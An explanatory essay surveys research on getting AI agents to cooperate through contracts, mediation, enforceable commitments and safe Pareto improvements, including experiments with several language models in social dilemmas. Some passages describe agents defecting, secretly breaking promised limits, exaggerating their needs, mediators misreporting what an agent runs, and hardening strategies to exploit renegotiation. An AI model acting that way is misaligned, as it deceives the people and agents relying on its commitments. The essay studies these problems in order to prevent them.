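A contract can rule out inefficient equilibria if one agent has the sole right to propose it. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does, and any other agent can veto the proposal. The paper proves that every subgame perfect equilibrium then maximizes welfare, if the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough.

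The proposer takes the whole gain, because the others will accept anything at least as good as playing without a contract. On the two-agent server, the proposer would end up with 20 and the other agent with 16. With ten agents, the proposer would receive about 25.3 and each of the others 1.19. No agent is worse off than without a contract, but every agent would want to be the proposer.

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents by reinforcement learning. In one environment, Cleanup, agents are rewarded for eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents neglect it. Contracts let one agent transfer reward to another for each polluted square the other cleans. They report that their training method brought welfare close to that of a single controller trained to run all the agents, and sometimes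 above it. Standard training with contracts was also nearly optimal in several environments.

These agents trained together, and the software transferred rewards automatically, so none of them could break a contract. Later experiments tried contracts with language models. Tewolde and colleagues mention two, from 2023 and 2024, and ran a much larger one themselves. These experiments support the general idea of contracts but don't replicate the original training results.

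### Six language models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions in total.

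One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as here. In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pot that grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers picked prices from $2 to $5, and each gained by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with a second player, who decided whether to share the returns.

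Without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it contributed about a fifth of the time.

The mechanisms worked as follows:

- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
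- With mediation, every player proposed a mediator, the players voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
- With contracts, they proposed and voted on payments in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0%) to full cooperation (100%). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models earned more:

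| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
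| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Average payoffs fell from 59% with a fixed partner to 32% when partners changed and their records were visible. Giving the models more history made the results worse, although in theory a fuller record should help, because it shows whether a partner defected to exploit someone or to punish an earlier defector. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Agents on a public server will meet many strangers, so experiments with fixed partners probably overstate how much restraint those agents will show.

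Selection for higher payoffs reduced welfare when there was no mechanism, but raised it almost to the maximum with repetition, mediation or contracts. Models that used these mechanisms badly, above all GPT-4o, earned less and lost users. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large groups without such mechanisms, where selfish programs spread. However, the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with specially designed agents to future work.

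For mediation and contracts, the experimenters ran a vote to select a single proposal and enforced the result, a large advantage that separately deployed agents may lack. Tewolde and colleagues expect that without the vote, the agents would have had severe trouble coordinating on one of several similar proposals. They also prove that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms. The models mostly avoided it, often because at least one of them wrote a good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did.

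Payoffs could be divided unevenly even when their average was high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation because of the payments it received, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude's average of 0.85 was below the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

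They also ran a stag hunt, which resembles the protocol game because all players do best if they coordinate on the riskier action. Contracts helped least here. The models averaged 3.67 out of a possible 5 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either form of reputation. Selection alone brought the average to 5. When agents only need to trust each other to make the same choice, a record of past choices may be more useful than a contract that weaker models struggle to understand.

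### What enforcement requires

In all these experiments, the software carried out every commitment. Outside the laboratory, someone has to check that agents do what they promised. A server operator can check loads fairly easily because it already measures them. Checking that a company is running the program it showed to others is much harder.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe two ways to hold agents to their commitments. One is to produce a cryptographic proof that the promised program generated each output. In 2023, this was possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor agents and punish violations, which has less overhead but fails if a single violation can be profitable enough. Sun and colleagues cite incidents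 in which someone exploited this weakness and caused a loss of $20 million. Several of them work for cryptocurrency organisations, so they have an interest in the technology, but their examples mostly concern its failures.

Penalties may have to be large. In the shared server example, if two agents promise to use 3 each, one of them can gain 2.25 by secretly using 4.5. If the operator catches only one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 22.5 to deter this, which is more than the 18 an honest agent earns per round.

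Whoever enforces the commitments can also abuse that position. On blockchains, shared ledgers that carry out financial commitments automatically, the party that decides the order of transactions can see other people's trades and insert its own just before them. Sun and colleagues expect mediators of AI agents to behave similarly. For example, a mediator could take bribes to misreport what an agent is running. They also expect agents to compete for the most profitable role, for instance by attacking the network to block rivals' proposals.

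Setting up an agreement uses resources too. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models a population of firms in which successful strategies spread. Firms do best by choosing different technologies, one of which is more profitable. A firm can pay to arrange a deal in which the firm with the better technology compensates the other. For example, if the technologies are worth 6 and 2, and the firm with the better one pays 1 to arrange the deal, compensation of 1.5 leaves both firms with 3.5. A firm that accepts the deal and then breaks it must pay damages.

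Whether such deals improved welfare depended strongly on the benefits, the severity of competition and how the deal divided the gains. In larger groups, deals were most valuable when the best outcome required a real mix of technologies. Ogbo and colleagues also draw on earlier research on cooperation, which found that commitments help only if enforcement is strong enough and the benefit justifies the cost of arranging them.

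On the shared server, two agents can gain only 4 in total by moving from equilibrium to the optimum, so an agreement that uses up more than that gain is not worth making. With ten agents, the possible gain is about 24, but more agents have to agree.

Perfect enforcement does not help if an agreement is based on false information. If an agent exaggerates its needs to get a larger share, for example, the contract will enforce the wrong division. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work on conditional commitments largely neglected this problem. It proposes commitments under which agents reveal private information only on certain conditions, and proves that, under some assumptions, they can reach outcomes that are efficient given the facts.

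## Can a commitment help without predicting how the agents will play?

Conditional commitments can support a huge range of outcomes, but agents still have to agree on one. To judge a deal, each agent needs some idea of what it would get without the deal, and the agents may disagree about that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the problem with Chicken with Concede, a game of chicken in which the column agent has a third option:

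| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

If a coin toss decided which agent dares and which swerves, each would receive 3 on average. An agent that already expects the other to swerve would refuse the toss, because it expects to get 5 by daring. If both agents are this confident, no fixed division can satisfy them, because together they would need 10 and the highest attainable welfare is 8. An agent that doubts the other will swerve also has a reason to hide its doubt, since claiming to expect 5 pressures the other to swerve.

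A safe Pareto improvement works despite this disagreement. The agents jointly commit to play a different game, in which every outcome is at least as good for each of them as the matching outcome of the original game, and at least one outcome is better for someone. They don't have to agree on which outcome they would otherwise have reached, and that outcome need not have been an equilibrium.

### Two assumptions in place of equilibrium

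The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, who make two assumptions about how agents play:

1. Agents never play strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions from a game doesn't change how they play the rest.
2. If two games have the same structure and no dominated actions, agents play them the same way.

Two games are isomorphic (have the same structure) if their actions can be matched so that each agent's payoffs in one game equal its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rescaling doesn't change the agent's best response to any belief. Agents that crash constantly can satisfy both assumptions, as long as they crash just as often in every game with the same structure.

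In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert with oil. Each country delegates the decision to a representative, who can claim the desert or hold back, with or without an army. If both claim it with armies, they fight a war and receive −3 each. Coming without an army is strictly dominated, because an armed rival would then invade. The governments can agree to limit their representatives to the unarmed options and instruct them to act as if both claiming the desert still gave each country −3. The representatives then face the same incentives as before and make the same claims, but if both claim the desert, each country actually receives 1.

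One owner can sometimes do this alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always gains by stealing from it, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner visibly rules out theft and adjusts the robot's goals so that its other incentives stay the same, the second robot does best by allowing free access. Both owners then gain, whichever projects the robots choose to work on.

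An operator could use the same reasoning to choose the rules of a server. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a principal that decides which game other agents will play. The principal can rank two games if the assumptions imply that one always turns out better, even if it does not know which equilibrium the agents would reach in either.

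### A token game for Chicken with Concede

In Chicken with Concede, the column agent always does better by swerving than by conceding. The first assumption therefore removes Concede, leaving an ordinary game of chicken. To improve on that game, the agents play a token game. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices simultaneously. These words have no effect by themselves, but the agents have committed in advance to what they will do in the real game after each combination:

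| Tokens (row, column) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the agents then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column agent concedes, row agent pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column agent concedes, row agent pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column agent concedes, row agent pays it 4 |

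Conceding gives the row agent 8 and the column agent 0, so the total to divide is 8. Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which is halfway between v and 5. No surviving payoff is above 5, so none falls. The token game has the same structure as the original game without Concede, so by the second assumption the agents play it the same way. Therefore neither agent loses and at least one gains, whatever they would have done.

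The agents could soften the crash further, but then the improvement would no longer be safe. Suppose they replaced the −2 with 4. An agent that wrote "dare" would get 4 instead of 3 against a darer, and 5 instead of 4 against a swerver, so both would dare and receive 4. That outcome is efficient, but it gives each agent less than the 5 that either might have received before. To keep the original incentives, a crash must give each agent less than the 3 it would get by swerving against a darer.

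How close the token game comes to efficiency therefore depends on how the agents play. In the equilibrium where each agent dares with probability 1/6, the token game raises welfare from about 5.3 to 7.7 out of a possible 8. If the agents always clash, it raises welfare from −18 to only −4.

The agents also have to choose among several safe improvements. Instead of halving the damage from a clash, they could add 1 to every surviving payoff, so that a lone darer received 6 and a clash gave each agent −8. An agent that expects to win the standoff prefers this version, while one that fears a clash prefers halving the damage. Either version is better than none, but the agents' preferences between them again depend on how they predict the game will be played. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

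### Burning, paying and betting

Sauerberg and Oesterheld examine what agents can achieve with three further kinds of commitment. One is a promise to destroy some of one's own payoff. In one of their games, the safe improvement raises the first agent's payoff from 4 to 5 in one outcome and leaves the second agent's at 0. The agents can achieve this by playing an outcome that gives each of them 5 and having the second agent destroy its 5. If the second agent kept the 5, its incentives would change and it might play differently.

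They prove that, apart from agreeing on one outcome that beats all the others, a token game with burning can be a safe improvement in a two-agent game in only two cases. In the first, no surviving outcome is Pareto-optimal, so the agents could improve on every one. In the second, exactly one pair of surviving payoffs is Pareto-optimal, that pair includes one agent's highest surviving payoff, and that agent has some lower payoff to raise. Where an ordinary token game fails, burning can benefit only one of the agents. The other has to destroy value for no gain of its own, so it would need strong enforcement or some reward for agreeing.

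Payments between agents help much more often. They make a safe improvement possible whenever no surviving outcome has the highest attainable welfare. If some surviving outcomes do, a safe improvement is still possible if one agent receives the same payoff in all of them, this is its best or worst surviving payoff, and it has another payoff to improve. The proof uses the fact that no agent's payoff can change in an outcome that already has the highest welfare, since a gain for one agent would be a loss for another. If an agent has two different payoffs in such outcomes, the straight-line formula for its payoffs has two fixed points and so leaves all of them unchanged.

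On the two-agent shared server, only a load of 4 each survives elimination, so a joint promise to use 3 each is a safe improvement. With three agents, even payments don't help. Every way of dividing a total load of 6 survives, each has the maximum welfare of 36, and an agent's payoff in these outcomes ranges from 0 to 36. (The theorem covers finite games, so this assumes that agents choose whole-number loads.)

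An outside bettor can get around this obstacle by buying a security from the agents. Each of the three agents names a load, but all commit to use only 2 each whatever they name, which earns them 36 in total. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the named loads would have earned it, and the bettor receives the rest. If they name 3 each, they keep 9 each and the bettor receives 9. A bettor who expects this would pay up to 9 for the security in advance. Split equally, a price of 9 raises each agent's payoff from 9 to 12, the efficient level. If the agents instead name 6 each, each ends up with −33, including its share of the price, which is only slightly better than the −36 it would get without the security, and the bettor receives 144.

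Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a bet works in almost every game. If the buyer considers every surviving outcome possible, the bet fails only when all surviving outcomes have equal welfare and no eliminated outcome has more. If the buyer pays the security's full expected value, the agents' expected welfare under the buyer's beliefs reaches the maximum.

However, the scheme has demanding conditions. The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. The price must not change their beliefs about each other, and the buyer must have no influence on how they play. On a public server, a buyer could violate the last condition by running its own agent. The agents also need enough money to pay out after bad outcomes, up to 48 each in the example above.

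To see how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-agent games with between three and nine actions per agent and random payoffs between 0 and 1. They measured gains as if every surviving outcome were equally likely:

| Type of commitment | Games with a safe improvement | Average welfare gain across all games |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
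| One fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Ordinary token games add little to agreeing on one outcome that is better than all the others. Token games with payments do much better, but they could benefit only one agent in 33% of all games and both agents in about 13%. Random payoffs are a poor model of servers and roads, so these frequencies are better for comparing methods than for forecasting.

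### Promises that others can check afterwards

The agreement between the two countries works only if each government can verify what the other's representative wants. With software agents, that means inspecting their goals, which is very hard when the agents are neural networks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for promises that others can check by observing what the agents did. A court could enforce such a promise, or an agent that broke it could lose its reputation.

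They study three kinds of commitment. In disarmament, agents promise not to use certain actions. In a token game, they commit to how they will act after each combination of tokens. In a default-conditional commitment, they reveal what they would have done and promise to do something better instead.

Their example of a token game has two countries disputing a sea passage. The surviving outcomes give them 2 each, 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or −10 each. An eliminated outcome, in which both claim the whole passage but only one sends its navy, gives 8 to one and −1 to the other, so its total of 7 is higher than that of any surviving outcome. By drawing lots between the two versions of this outcome, with a 2/3 chance of the one that favours the first country, they can turn 5 and 0 into 5 and 2 without any payments. The general formula is 0.6v + 2. (The paper lists −5.5 for the war outcome, but its formula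 gives −4, which the countries could achieve by tossing a fair coin between war and joint control.)

If the agents can draw lots, a computer can quickly decide whether a suitable token game exists. Deciding whether disarmament can help is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large games. Default-conditional commitments by all the agents are the most powerful of the three arrangements, since a safe improvement exists whenever any surviving outcome can be Pareto-improved.

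Default-conditional commitments also seem the best suited to frozen policies. An operator could run the policies on the original game in a simulation, record the result, and carry out a better outcome. Nobody would have to assume that the policies play a new game as they play the old one. But the owners would have to prove that they would have deployed the same policies anyway, since an owner that expected the commitment to make a crash less harmful could submit a more aggressive policy.

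### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the improvement into programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy and works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default strategy.
2. If it does, work out what the two default strategies would do against each other.
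3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, play the default outcome.

In their example, two assistants have to pick the same one of three meeting slots. The first slot gives their owners 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners receive 0. Programs that both propose the third slot as a fallback would give each owner 1.

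DiGiovanni and colleagues let each owner have probabilistic, possibly wrong beliefs about the other's program. They prove that an owner never expects to lose by making its program willing to renegotiate, provided the owner is certain that other programs won't punish this willingness. To reduce the selection problem, programs can propose whole sets of acceptable outcomes and adjust them to the other program's proposals. With this method, and under a further no-punishment assumption, each owner is sure of at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. This guarantee is 1 in the meeting example and can't generally be higher.

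The no-punishment assumptions matter a great deal here. In chicken without the option to concede, every efficient outcome gives each agent at least 1, so renegotiation could replace a crash with 1 each. An owner that counted on this would make its default strategy dare every time. Against a darer it would get 1, as it would by swerving, and against a swerver it would get 5 instead of 3. If both owners did this, each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by both swerving. The token game for Chicken with Concede removes this incentive by keeping the payoff from a clash low.

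The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues worked, discusses two safeguards against such hardening in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Under participation independence, an agent demands no more than it would have if the other had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known about the refusal before setting them. The Center has not settled whether the second condition is necessary. It also acknowledges that the existing results depend on agents being able to verify exactly how another program would have behaved in other circumstances, which will often be impossible with neural networks.

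### When the agents are learned policies

Learned policies can violate both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions. For example, some learners keep playing dominated actions. If the column agent in Chicken with Concede sometimes conceded, the row agent would receive 8 each time. In the token game, the row agent can never receive more than 5, so the commitment could leave it worse off.

Policies may also react to a game's presentation. For example, a change in wording altered how often language models chose a pre-filled value. If two policies that would otherwise have swerved both wrote "dare" in the token game, each would receive −2 instead of 3. A frozen policy that was never trained on a token game might choose its token almost arbitrarily, or be unable to choose one.

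Even the scale of payoffs can change how agents play. The drivers on two cubic roads swung back and forth when they learned too fast. Halving every cost keeps the game's structure the same, but it affects the drivers as much as halving their learning rate would, so it can stop the swings.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer some of these objections. They say that game theorists have rarely questioned the removal of dominated actions, but concede that it becomes implausible if agents play repeatedly or can make further commitments. This is a serious limit, because agents on a shared server often play repeatedly. On labels, they reply that any context that affects play should count as additional information, separate from the game. The second assumption would then not apply to games where context matters, unless somebody translated the context along with the actions. This reply defends the assumption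 by narrowing it, and might exclude most cases involving language models.

They also show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining agents that each own a book with one page for every possible game structure. An agent removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left and plays the action recommended there. A developer could build something similar around a frozen policy, with software that removes dominated actions, puts all payoffs on a standard scale and gives the actions standard labels before the policy chooses. This would work only for policies that take a payoff table as input, and not for one that acts on raw traffic data.

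The experiments with random games test how often safe improvements exist if the assumptions hold, but they involve no trained agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make commitments that rule out safe improvements, and reports from informal experience that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even after a lot of explanation. Researchers have also tried to give language-model agents surrogate goals, a related idea. Such an agent gives the same weight to preventing a harmless loss, such as someone burning their own money, as to preventing harm to its owner, so that anyone making threats can threaten the harmless loss instead. This work tests whether an agent treats the two kinds of threat alike, which is only part of what the second assumption requires.

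Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would be fairly simple. Two separately trained policies could play both Chicken with Concede and its token game many times, and the experimenters could compare how often each outcome occurred in the two games.
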